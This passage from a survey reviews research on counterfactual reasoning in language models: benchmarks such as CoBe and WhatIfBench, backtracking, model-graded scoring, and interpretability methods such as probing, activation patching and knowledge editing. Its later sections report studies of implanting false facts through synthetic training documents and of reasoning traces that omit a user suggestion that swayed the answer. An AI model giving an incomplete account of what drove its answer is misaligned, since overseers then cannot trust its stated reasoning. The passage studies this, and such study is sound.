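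Researchers still use the dataset and still score endings by counting shared words. Girard and Piccardi (2026), in *DTO*, warn that such scores can overvalue unchanged text, as one of their examples shows. Julie was going to score the winning goal, but the altered premise puts her in the stands. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, wrote an ending in which Ashley still passes "her" the ball, she shoots wide and the game is a tie. That ending scored 66.7 on ROUGE-L, another measure of shared wording, higher than the 62.7 for an ending in which Julie cheers from the stands as her team wins.

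Their remedy is to subtract the answer's similarity to the original ending:

Δ = M(answer, human rewrite) − M(answer, original ending),

where M is any measure of similarity. This penalizes copying. It still can't recognize a good ending that the human rewriter didn't think of, or a bad one that happens to use the right words.

### CoBe's conditions for a valid edit

Raghavan and colleagues, who used the Kennedy case to separate rewriting from continuation, replaced the human answer with a list of conditions. CoBe contains 2,377 scenarios with an average length of 38 words. The researchers wrote a core set by hand, produced variations with the help of language models and checked the results themselves. For each scenario they listed the facts that should change and the facts that should not. An answer can go wrong in five ways:

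1. It changes an event that the intervention would not affect.
2. It leaves alone an event that the intervention would affect.
3. It uses the wrong connecting word, such as "because" where the new story needs "despite".
4. It moves a quantity in the wrong direction.
5. It changes a background fact that the story implies but doesn't state.

An answer fails if it contains a single error. In one scenario, a heatwave overheats a server room and a website goes down. Asked what would have happened if the room had not overheated, Qwen-7B wrote that "due to" the heatwave, temperatures remained stable. In another, Sato walks east across the Brooklyn Bridge at 8 a.m., facing the sun. Llama 3 8B moved the walk to 6 p.m. but still had her facing the setting sun, which would have been behind her.

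The example of Professor Vance tests whether a model confuses a pattern with a cause. He has noticed that the sky stays clear whenever he plays classical music on the drive to his observatory. On the night of a rare comet he drives in silence, and thick clouds hide the comet. The model is asked what would have happened if he had played music. Following Pearl's three steps, we take the evening as it was, with clouds on the way, switch on the music and work out what follows. Car stereos don't affect clouds, so he still misses the comet. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that the sky would have been clear and the view brilliant. That answer would have misled him if he had really wanted to know whether driving in silence made him miss the comet.

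Raghavan and colleagues turned on extended reasoning wherever a model offered it, at medium or default effort. Each score averages three phrasings of the request:

| Model | Valid edits |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.4% |
| Gemma-27B | 48.5% |
| Phi-4 | 43.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 36.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.6% |

The most common error was changing events that the intervention would not affect. Gemma-27B, a far smaller model with downloadable weights, scored only four points below Claude, and the researchers conclude that larger models alone won't solve the problem.

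The one-error rule makes the models' scores lower than their accuracy on individual edits. If an answer has to meet k conditions, and a model meets each one independently with probability p, it passes with probability p<sup>k</sup>. GPT-5.4-Pro's score of 55.7% would require a p of only about 0.89 with five conditions, or about 0.82 with three. So it may get most of the individual decisions right and still fail almost half of the scenarios. Whether the rule is too harsh depends on the use. In a legal argument about causation, for example, one wrong fact can make the rest worthless.

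### When changing the past is a fair answer

In another of CoBe's scenarios, a surgeon sees a broken femur on a scan and schedules an operation. The model must say what would have happened if he had recommended physiotherapy instead. In the expected answer, the femur is still broken, so the baffled staff report the decision to the hospital's medical board. Claude Opus 4.7 failed because it changed the injury, writing that the bone was intact and the soft tissue inflamed, which made physiotherapy sensible.

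Surgeons don't normally prescribe physiotherapy for a broken femur, though, so a reader could interpret the question as being about a patient for whom this surgeon would have prescribed it. Philosophers and psychologists call this interpretation backtracking. It keeps the causal laws and changes the earlier facts.

The choice of reading can change the answer even when everyone agrees on the causal model. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* gives an example with three equations:

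X = U<sub>X</sub>, Y = X + U<sub>Y</sub>, Z = X + Y + U<sub>Z</sub>.

Suppose we observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. The background values must then be 1, 1 and −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3? An intervention sets Y to 3 and leaves X at 1, so Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. On the backtracking reading, Y was 3 because X, U<sub>Y</sub> or both were different. If only X changed, to 2, then Z = 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. If X and U<sub>Y</sub> were both 1.5, then Z = 3.5. If only U<sub>Y</sub> changed, then Z is 3 again. The backtracking question has several defensible answers, which makes it much harder to mark.

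In *Back on track*, Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado use a firing squad to illustrate two ways of reading a what-if question. Anne gives the signal, Bob and Chuck both shoot, and Dan dies. Either shot would have killed him. Would Dan have survived if Bob had not shot? On Pearl's reading he would not, because Chuck still shoots. On a backtracking reading he would. Bob always obeys, so if he didn't shoot, Anne can't have given the signal, and Chuck didn't shoot either.

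Earlier experiments had found both patterns. In one, about 80% of participants kept the original cause and said the final effect would still have occurred, while in another almost everyone backtracked. Gerstenberg and colleagues noticed that participants in the first had answered about the effect before the cause, while those in the second had usually started with the cause. They then gave 320 people questions about simple devices wired like the firing squad and varied the order. People backtracked more when they had to consider the cause first, and most did not backtrack when asked directly about the effect. In the earlier work, people also backtracked less when a component was described as having "failed" than when it was described as having "not operated", presumably because a failure suggests a local fault.

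In *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning*, Navarre, Quillien and colleagues fitted four models of human reasoning to the same data. In the best-fitting model, people backtrack and treat their earlier answers as facts about the imagined world. For example, someone who has just decided that Anne gave no signal assumes this when answering the question about Dan.

This matters for CoBe because a rewritten story usually describes causes before their effects. The writer reaches the scan before the surgeon's decision, and once the new version says the bone is intact, everything afterwards has to be consistent with that. A language model writes in the same order. The task may therefore encourage backtracking more than a direct question about consequences would, in both people and models.

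Raghavan and colleagues doubt that the models misread the question, because scores barely changed between the three phrasings. But none of the three includes an instruction to keep earlier events as they were. They ask what "would have happened" or "would have occurred", or what happens if the change had occurred.

In some scenarios, a writer can do little of interest except backtrack. In one, steel with a high carbon content is brittle and fractures in the forge, and the question is what would have happened if it had not fractured. The fracture is the last event in the story, so it has no consequences to work out. The expected answer repeats the story and adds that the steel held anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 lowered the carbon content, which is probably how an engineer would explain steel that held.

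A few marks look doubtful under any interpretation of the task. In one scenario, the narrator hears that parking near a temple fills up early and leaves home before sunrise. Asked for a version with plenty of parking all morning, GPT-5.4-Pro had the narrator leave after sunrise. The researchers marked this as a failure because a morning ceremony requires leaving before sunrise anyway. Most readers would surely think the narrator left early because of the parking.

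Backtracking doesn't justify Sato's misplaced sun or the heatwave that kept a server room cool, and it only weakly justifies Professor Vance's clear sky. If "whenever" describes a rule without exceptions, then a night with music must have been a clear night, but few people would believe in such a rule. CoBe's most common error therefore includes both real confusion about causes and backtracking, and the headline scores don't separate them.

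### What would people score?

Claude Opus 4.7 marked all the answers, including its own, by returning a single letter for each condition. To check its marking, three experts judged 100 answers from one of the models. All three agreed on 65. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement with one another was 0.50, and Claude's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.55.

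The experts were instructed to fail any answer that changed events the intervention would not affect, and one of the two worked examples was an answer that failed for changing an earlier event. Their agreement is therefore evidence that they could apply the examiners' rule, but not that they would have read the questions that way themselves.

Even with that rule, the experts were much more generous than the judge. The judge failed 21 answers that most experts passed, while the reverse happened only twice. The published error rates imply that the experts passed 67 of the 100 answers and the judge passed 48. If the same pattern held for GPT-5.4-Pro, human markers would have given it about 71% instead of 55.7%. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but the gap of about 15 points is far larger than the three points that separate the leading models.

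Raghavan and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge handling chemistry, other specialist subjects and strict grammar better than the experts. They may be right about some of the 21 cases. But the judge also used a list of facts for each scenario, while the experts were given only general rules. Some of the extra failures could come from lists that are too narrow, as in the parking example.

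CoBe has no human score to compare with the models' scores because nobody asked people to write the edits. The experts disagreed on a third of the answers even after reading the rules, and the experiments on backtracking suggest that some untrained people would change the surgeon's patient, as Claude did. People would probably do better than the models on the professor's clouds. Overall, they would probably score well below 100%, and without a human score we can't tell how much of the models' shortfall is a failure of causal reasoning.

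### Essays about alternate worlds

CoBe's scenarios are short enough for a researcher to list what should change, but that isn't possible for a question such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Good answers might discuss different effects, such as the slower spread of the mobile internet or the devices people would have carried instead. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang and colleagues introduce WhatIfBench, a test designed to mark the explanation without requiring any particular outcome.

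They collected 611 questions from Quora, the *What If* column of the web comic xkcd, and forums devoted to alternate history and invented worlds, and kept 220. Of these, 113 are about science and technology, 79 about history and society, and 28 about both. The marking system, PRISM, uses GPT-5.4 in three stages:

1. It splits the answer into separate claims and labels the relations between them. Some are causal ("cause", "condition", "result" or "consequence"), and others, such as "contrast" and "background", are not.
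2. It decides for each causal link whether the answer explicitly supports it. The *process score* is the share of links that pass.
3. It marks the answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question, such as keeping to the premise, covering the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty. The *rubric score* is the average mark, turned into a percentage.

If E is the set of causal links, s(e) is 1 for a supported link and 0 otherwise, and r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>n</sub> are the marks on the n criteria, then

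process = (1/|E|) Σ s(e), rubric = (1/n) Σ (r<sub>j</sub>/10) and final = (process + rubric)/2.

An answer that only restates the question gets a final score of about 6, because the lowest possible rubric score is 10.

Six models answered the questions, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. Wang and colleagues do not specify a level of reasoning effort. They also looked for recurring faults in each model's weak answers, meaning those with a final score below 60. The last two columns show how many of these had two of the faults:

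| Model | Process | Rubric | Final | Premise drift | Causal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 14.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 | 30.3% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 38.8% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 35.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 | 38.8% | 59.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 | 38.6% | 66.5% |

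GPT-5.5's weak answers departed from the altered premise, a fault called premise drift, less than half as often as any other model's. The most common fault for every model was a causal gap, which is an unsupported link or a missing step between the premise and a consequence. That finding is partly circular because the researchers assigned the faults using PRISM's own scores and comments, and an answer with a low process score is almost bound to have causal gaps.

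All six models had higher process scores on science than on history and society. GPT-5.5 scored 72.8 on science and 57.4 on history and society. Physical laws limit what can follow from a change, whereas the consequences of a different treaty depend on what many people would have decided. But historical prose may also leave more causal links unstated, which would lower PRISM scores too.

### What PRISM's scores measure

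The process score measures whether an answer makes its causal links clear, not whether they are true. The prompt tells GPT-5.4 to accept a link only if the answer itself makes it clear, and to reject one that only outside knowledge supports. For example, if an answer plainly states that people without smartphones would have walked less, and that cities would therefore have built more trams, both links pass. An answer that gives sound consequences but leaves the reader to infer the connection loses marks. Factual accuracy matters only in the rubric, which limits the marks for an answer with a serious factual error.

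A process score of 66 also doesn't mean that a third of the model's causal claims were unsound. GPT-5.4 extracts the links itself, so it may add a link that the text doesn't claim and then reject it. People who audited the extracted graphs judged 93% to 95% of the causal relations valid, but PRISM passed only 54% to 66% of the causal links, so its scoring rule must be much stricter than the audit.

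An additional experiment suggests that the layout of an answer also matters. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the CausalCoT prompt, which was designed for formal causal questions. Its process score fell from 72.8 to 64.0 on science questions and rose from 57.4 to 68.3 on history and society. The prompt seems more likely to have changed how explicitly the model stated its links than how well it reasoned, since it's hard to see why it would make the model worse at science and better at history. The overall process score hardly changed, while the rubric score rose from 63.3 to 68.4.

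GPT-5.4 belongs to the same family as the winner, so it might have favored GPT-5.5's style. The researchers checked this by having Claude Sonnet 5 mark all the answers again:

| Model | Marked by GPT-5.4 | Marked by Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 | 53.8 |
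| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 | 52.4 |

The ranking stayed the same, and the Claude judge gave GPT-5.5 a slightly larger lead over Claude Opus 4.7. This is good evidence against judges favoring models from their own family. It doesn't rule out errors that both judges share, since they applied the same rules and criteria.

Longer answers had no clear advantage either. GPT-5.5 scored 65.2 when told to write more, 65.6 when told to be brief and 64.6 with the ordinary prompt. The test covered only this model, but the results make it unlikely that GPT-5.5 won simply by writing more.

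PRISM's final scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human scores, compared with 0.94 between two people's scores. PRISM is close enough to human scoring to rank models whose scores differ by several points, but it is less reliable for a single answer. People who apply the process rule judge whether an answer states its links, as GPT-5.4 does, so agreement between them doesn't show that they agree about the facts.

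The test may also measure general ability more than counterfactual reasoning. The six models ranked in nearly the same order on it as on a broad index of model performance (a rank correlation of 0.94). Their ranking on CounterBench, the test with invented words and long causal chains, matched that index much less closely (0.37). Both figures are imprecise because they are based on only six models. GPT-5.5 scored 83.6% on CounterBench in this comparison, which supports the suspicion that its score of about 50% in the CLadder audit was due to the test setup.

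### Marking when several answers could be right

One published example in WhatIfBench is the question of what would have happened if American women had flown in combat in World War II. According to the answer, the military benefit would have been modest, and the effect on women's standing after the war would have been larger. The answer received 25 of 50 marks, with its lowest mark, 3 out of 10, given because it didn't describe an earlier change in American society that would have made such a policy believable.

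An answer that supplied such a change would probably fail CoBe, because the policy did not cause the attitudes that came before it, yet the other test requires this backtracking. Both requirements are defensible. Philosophers disagree about whether counterfactuals should backtrack, and *Backtracking Counterfactuals* quotes the view that historical ones do. A historian who asks about women pilots may well want to know how the policy could have come about. Someone who wants to know what the policy itself would have achieved needs to hold the attitudes of 1941 fixed, because a more equal society might have treated its women veterans better even without women in combat.

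Using a model as the judge doesn't settle this, because someone still has to choose the rule it applies, and that choice can determine whether a sensible answer passes. Both studies show that a model can apply a rule fairly consistently, and a second model will often apply it the same way.

An answer is faulty under either rule if it departs from the premise, contradicts itself, or gets a basic fact wrong, such as putting the evening sun in the east. A specialist can also assess its causal claims, even when nobody can say which of several possible futures would have followed. For the women pilots, a military historian could check whether the shortage of aircrew was severe enough for extra pilots to matter. PRISM doesn't include specialist checks, which would be expensive to add for 220 questions on topics ranging from planets to dynasties.

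Examiners could also remove much of the ambiguity by stating which facts to keep. They could ask what would have happened if the surgeon had seen the same fracture and recommended physiotherapy anyway, and then ask what the scan would have had to show for him to recommend it. A model that follows the questions should keep the fracture in its first answer and change it in its second. If Claude did that, its original answer was a different reading of an ambiguous request. If it removed the fracture both times, it failed to follow a premise that the first question stated explicitly.

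## What happens inside the model

When Claude removed the fracture from the surgeon's story, it might have reasoned backward from the new decision to its possible causes, or it might have written about the kind of injury that usually appears alongside physiotherapy. Either process could produce the same words, so some researchers examine the computation behind them.

A language model converts each token of its prompt into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates that state in a series of layers. GPT-2 small, which researchers often study, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. Each layer adds two results to the state at each token:

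h<sub>l</sub> = h<sub>l−1</sub> + a<sub>l</sub> + m<sub>l</sub>,

where h<sub>l</sub> is the state after layer l. The term a<sub>l</sub> comes from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and m<sub>l</sub> comes from a block of artificial neurons that works on one token at a time. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the final state of the last token.

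### Reading a state and changing it

A probe tests whether a hidden state contains a particular piece of information. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model registers that Kennedy is alive in an alternate history. They would

1. run the model on many stories, half of which have Kennedy survive, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token;
2. train a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of story apart from the saved numbers alone; and
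3. test the classifier on new stories.

If the classifier succeeds, the information is in the hidden state, but the model may not use it. Stories in which Kennedy survives also contain different words, and the classifier may have picked up on those. In their lecture slides, *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, Jin and Harrasse note that hidden states have so many dimensions that a classifier can often separate even randomly labeled examples.

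Activation patching tests whether the state matters to the output. The researchers would

1. run the model on a story in which Kennedy survives and save one hidden state;
2. run it on a matching story in which he dies, and overwrite the hidden state at the same place with the saved one; and
3. let the model continue, and see whether its next words now fit a story in which he is alive.

In Pearl's terms, a probe observes a hidden state H, while a patch sets it to a new value, which is the intervention do(H = h′). Just as changing the scorekeeper's total doesn't change the dice, changing a hidden state from which a probe can decode that Kennedy is alive may not change what the model writes.

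Patching can also mislead. A patch copies everything in the state, so the two prompts should differ only in the fact under study. If a patch has no effect, the model may still use the information, because it may hold another copy elsewhere.

Both methods require access to a model's internal states, so researchers outside the large companies mostly study small models with downloadable weights. They also tend to use short prompts with one-word answers, because information is hard to follow through long and varied text.

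### When the prompt contradicts a known fact

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a model's stored knowledge. A typical prompt reads "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and the model supplies the next word. Across 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the true answer ("Apple") above the false one only 4% of the time, while Pythia-6.9B, a larger open model, did so 30% of the time.

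The researchers estimated how much each attention head raised or lowered the scores of the two words. In GPT-2, two of the 144 heads accounted for about 70% of the total effect favoring the true answer. Both heads attended to the false word and lowered its score, rather than raising the score of the true one. Multiplying those two heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia raised it from 30% to 50%. These interventions show that the heads affect the answer.

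In this test, the model could follow the premise by copying "Google" from the end of the sentence it had just read. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it was doing more than that. With "Fact Check" in place of "Redefine", GPT-2 still gave the false answer 97% of the time, compared with 95% for "Redefine". A model that understood these words would presumably have repeated the false claim less often after "Fact Check". Turning the second sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone?") raised true answers from 5% to 50%. The two sets of prompts were not identical, but rewording appears to have raised true answers as much as the change to the attention heads did. GPT-2 was mostly repeating a sentence, an especially simple form of associational continuation.

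The two heads also mattered less on other subjects. Over half of the original prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and many of the product names contained the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". Boosting the heads made true answers more common than false ones in only three subject categories, all related to vehicles, computers or telecoms. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar intervention raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell whether that model uses more heads for this task or their method had failed to find the right ones.

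### One direction for reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a more general difference between working out an answer and remembering it. They collected questions that require reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, and questions that require memory, such as the capital of the United States. For each layer, they subtracted the average hidden state for the memory questions from the average for the reasoning questions:

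r = mean(h | reasoning) − mean(h | memory).

The result, r, is a direction in the space of hidden states. A question's position along r correlated strongly with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question needed (rank correlation 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B).

To test whether the direction affects answers, the researchers added a multiple of it to the hidden states:

h′ = h + αr.

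They used positive values of α on reasoning tests and negative values on memory tests, and chose the size of α on separate questions. The models were base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam, which GPT-4o's ratings divided into a reasoning part and a memory part, and PopQA is a set of factual questions:

| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA |
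|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 53.1% | 41.1% → 48.3% | 33.4% → 35.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2% → 44.7% | 61.9% → 63.5% | 37.5% → 50.1% | 29.2% → 30.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8% → 21.7% | 35.1% → 36.2% | 37.8% → 43.6% | 30.1% → 30.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3% → 16.5% | 11.5% → 12.3% | 19.4% → 25.0% | 19.2% → 20.1% |

Across all the tests, including two further ones in Chinese and other languages, the gains ranged from 0 to 15.5 points, and nearly all the large ones were on MMLU-Pro. The average gain was about two points on GSM8K, whose word problems most clearly require several steps of reasoning. If the direction were a general switch from recall to reasoning, that gain should have been larger. Some of the improvement on MMLU-Pro may come from better handling of the multiple-choice format.

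Hong and colleagues also selected 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered incorrectly, with hidden states on the "wrong" side of the boundary between reasoning and memory. Moving the states to the other side raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. But accuracy that starts at 0% can only rise, and random answers would have scored about 10%, because MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options.

Another problem is that reasoning questions and memory questions use different words. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared 200 mathematics problems with 200 trivia questions of similar length. In Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a single direction separated the two groups with 99.75% accuracy, but a classifier given only the words in each question reached 96%. The direction may therefore mostly distinguish mathematics from trivia. Hong and colleagues' intervention shows that moving along such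 a direction changes answers, but it doesn't show what the direction represents.

Nabi also compared the model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The average angle between the two models' directions was about 63 degrees, although each direction still separated the questions almost perfectly in its own model. A direction measured before such training may therefore not work afterwards.

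A better test would keep the wording the same and change only whether the model can answer from memory. For example, researchers could ask the same calendar question about a seven-day week and an eight-day week. Jin and Harrasse list counterfactual information among the open questions for this line of research.

### Intermediate steps and changing situations

To answer a two-step question, a model could work out the intermediate fact or recall a familiar answer directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, tested this with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The researchers broke down the model's activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to recognizable concepts. They found features for Texas and for naming a capital, which together led to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with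 features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", according to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*.

This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step on this question, because changing the step changed the answer in the predicted way. The change also resembles the counterfactual "If Dallas were in California, the capital of its state would be Sacramento." But the researchers made the change themselves, whereas a model given that premise in a prompt must first replace Texas with California on its own. The questions about Paris and the Eiffel Tower suggest that models often fail at that stage.

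In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied longer sequences of changes. Their prompts describe what is in seven boxes, give commands to put, remove or move objects, and end with an incomplete sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They tested Gemma 2 2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama 3.1 70B, which had to complete the sentence immediately.

Researchers who probed CodeLlama-13B concluded that it gathers the relevant information when it reaches the question, instead of updating a picture of all the boxes after every command. Probes at the last word correctly identified whether an object was in the box in question almost 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes for the location of every mentioned object scored below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a simple probe can miss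 information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

The removal command shows why probing isn't enough. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could detect the removal in the hidden states of both "jar" and "2", and more accurately in "2". But erasing this information from "2" didn't affect whether the model named the jar, while erasing it from "jar" made the model name the jar again. The model was therefore using a tag that marked the jar as removed, regardless of the box. This crude method works on the original test because each object appears in only one box.

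From this, Tang and colleagues predicted three kinds of mistake that the original test could not reveal. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out an object that was still in the box:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the command removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the command removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
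| The peach leaves Box 1 and then goes into Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The hat example is a little unfair, since a reader might assume that the command gave the wrong box number and take the hat out anyway. The pill example does not have this problem. In these two situations, erasing the tag restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures. Llama's 1% in the last row suggests that the larger model also tracks the order of events, which a simple "removed" tag would not record.

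To reason from an altered premise, a model also has to remove one thing and leave the rest alone. The most common error in CoBe was changing events that the intervention wouldn't affect. A tag that deletes every pill could produce this error, but the tasks and models are too different to assume that it does. Writing out the contents of each box after every command might also avoid the problem, since the model would never have to combine many changes at once.

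### Ruling out an answer

Many altered premises contain a "not", such as Oswald not shooting Kennedy. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested whether models can rule out a familiar answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be correct. Eight models still gave the original answer between 37% and 71% of the time. The rate was 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

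These questions are strange, and some people would assume the "not" was a typo, so the failure rates may overstate the models' difficulty with negation in ordinary text. However, models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it, even though knowing the right answer should make it easier to avoid.

Yoon and colleagues traced the process mainly in Gemma 3 12B. Patching showed that "not" affected the final state, which produces the answer, mostly indirectly, by changing the states of words such as "the capital of". The change in the final state was similar across questions, and subtracting its average restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases.

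After this change, some attention heads attended less to "Spain", which weakened the retrieval of "Madrid". Others kept the answer within the right category, here cities. Certain neurons then promoted a favored alternative, such as "Paris", largely regardless of which answer the question ruled out. A model that favors Paris would therefore be especially likely to fail when asked what is *not* the capital of France. In the results, models did repeat the original answer much more often when it was also their favored alternative.

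The same process was present but weaker when the model failed. The share of one head's attention that went to words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model gave a new answer, and from 38% to 17% when it repeated the old one. Yoon and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to weak suppression of the original answer, but their interventions point more toward the neurons that promote alternatives. Blocking the selected heads from using words such as "Spain" changed only 5% of the repeated answers, while doubling the neurons' response to the negation changed 41%.

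Psychological research suggests that people usually think of the original answer and use it to decide what to exclude. Gemma seems instead to make one answer less likely and a popular substitute more likely, which often works but is closer to association than to reasoning from the word "not".

### Facts written into the model

Developers can also edit a model's stored facts instead of contradicting them in the prompt. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also say that the tower is in Italy and that a visitor to Paris can't climb it.

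In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024) tested about 5,000 edits. They found that the editing methods of the time changed the model's answer to a question but did not consistently change related facts that depended on it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) further trained models on many artificial documents that treated a false fact as true. Unlike models given targeted edits or simple prompts, these models often applied the fact to questions several steps removed from it and defended it when challenged. False facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were less stable, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

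Even when a fact is deeply implanted, the model may not have worked out its consequences. A large set of training documents about an Eiffel Tower in Rome might mention Italian ticket prices and views of the Tiber, so the model could learn many of the consequences directly. A stricter test would use consequences that none of the documents mention.

### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

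A reasoning model also writes out intermediate steps. That text might determine the answer, or it might only accompany an answer the model reaches another way. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tested this on chains of made-up facts.

Suppose a prompt says that Blick's guardian is Grunkum, Grunkum's rival is Tavo, and Pell's rival is Osk. When asked for the rival of Blick's guardian, the model writes "Grunkum" as its first step and then answers "Tavo". The researchers make a second prompt in which Blick's guardian is Pell, and save the model's hidden states as it writes "Pell". They then copy those states into the original run at the place where the model wrote "Grunkum". The text still says "Grunkum", but the answer should change to "Osk" if it depends on the internal content of that step. Checking for this specific answer is a stronger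 test than checking whether the copied states cause any mistake.

The questions required two to six steps, or hops, with 50 questions of each length. The researchers used only runs in which the model had answered correctly in the right format. For comparison, they also replaced "Grunkum" with "Pell" in the written text and let the model continue:

| Share of answers that changed as predicted | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
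|---|---|---|
| Usable runs | 224 of 250 | 120 of 250 |
| Patched step, all lengths | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Patched step, two hops | 75–79% | 68.4% |
| Patched step, six hops | 75–79% | 29.7% |
| Edited text, all lengths | 88.2% | 67.6% |

The paper gives only a range for Qwen3-4B at each length. Applying the same patches at random places in the model's run produced the predicted answer only 11% of the time. Patching the original fact in the prompt did so 83% of the time, and patching the written step was nearly as effective. For this model and task, most of the written steps clearly affected the answer.

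Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text exaggerates how much the model relies on its written reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, the gap between editing the text and patching the model's internal state was 20 points on two-hop questions and 7 points on six-hop ones. But their conclusion holds only if the patch is the better measure. The patch replaces the state at only one layer, and the earlier layers still process the word "Grunkum". When the two names differ in length, the patch also leaves out part of one. An incomplete patch would have a smaller effect even if the model relied on the step entirely. Moreover, a model that changes its answer after rereading an edited step is using its written reasoning.

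The researchers also interpret Qwen3-1.7B's fall to 29.7% as a sign that its steps become mere narration on harder questions. A simpler explanation is that the model makes mistakes later in the chain. After a change to the first of six steps, it has to get the other five right to reach the predicted answer. Editing the text raised the score by at most 19 points at any length, so on six-hop questions the model reached the predicted answer less than half the time even when the new step was visible.

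Whether written steps matter also depends on the task. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, replaced models' written steps with random reasoning and measured the accuracy of the answers. DeepSeek-R1 first writes a long "thinking" section and then a shorter explanation, and this test changed only the explanation. The last three tasks are logic tests:

| Task | GPT-4, own steps | GPT-4, random steps | DeepSeek-R1, own steps | DeepSeek-R1, random steps |
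|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 27.8% |
| Multiplication | 81.6% | 4.0% | 99.0% | 65.2% |
| ProofWriter | 70.8% | 62.6% | 89.3% | 79.3% |
| FOLIO | 68.6% | 63.7% | 79.9% | 63.7% |
| LogiQA | 68.8% | 68.3% | 80.7% | 74.0% |

GPT-4 could add without its written steps but could hardly multiply without them. DeepSeek-R1's answers depended on the explanation in every task, which Fu and colleagues regard as closer to ideal reasoning. But in the addition task, nonsense in the explanation, which a careful reasoner would have noticed, usually led the model to a wrong answer, even though it could nearly always add correctly and still had access to its original thinking.

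Replacing DeepSeek-R1's thinking section instead lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. The thinking may still improve the answer by improving the explanation, but this test would hide that effect because the researchers kept the original explanation in place. Similarly, comparing only patients with the same blood pressure after treatment would hide the effect of a drug that works by lowering blood pressure.

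A model's written reasoning can also leave out something that influenced it. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) asked two small reasoning-capable models whether people telling personal stories had behaved badly. In half of the prompts, the user added that the storyteller seemed to be in the wrong. This suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma 4 E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A search of 500 responses from each model found that Gemma explicitly mentioned the suggestion in only 4 and DeepSeek in 113.

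The researchers wanted to find out where in the model the suggestion had its effect. They kept each response fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the suggestion. They then patched selected hidden states from one run into the other and measured how much of the difference disappeared:

recovery = 1 − (difference after patching / difference before patching).

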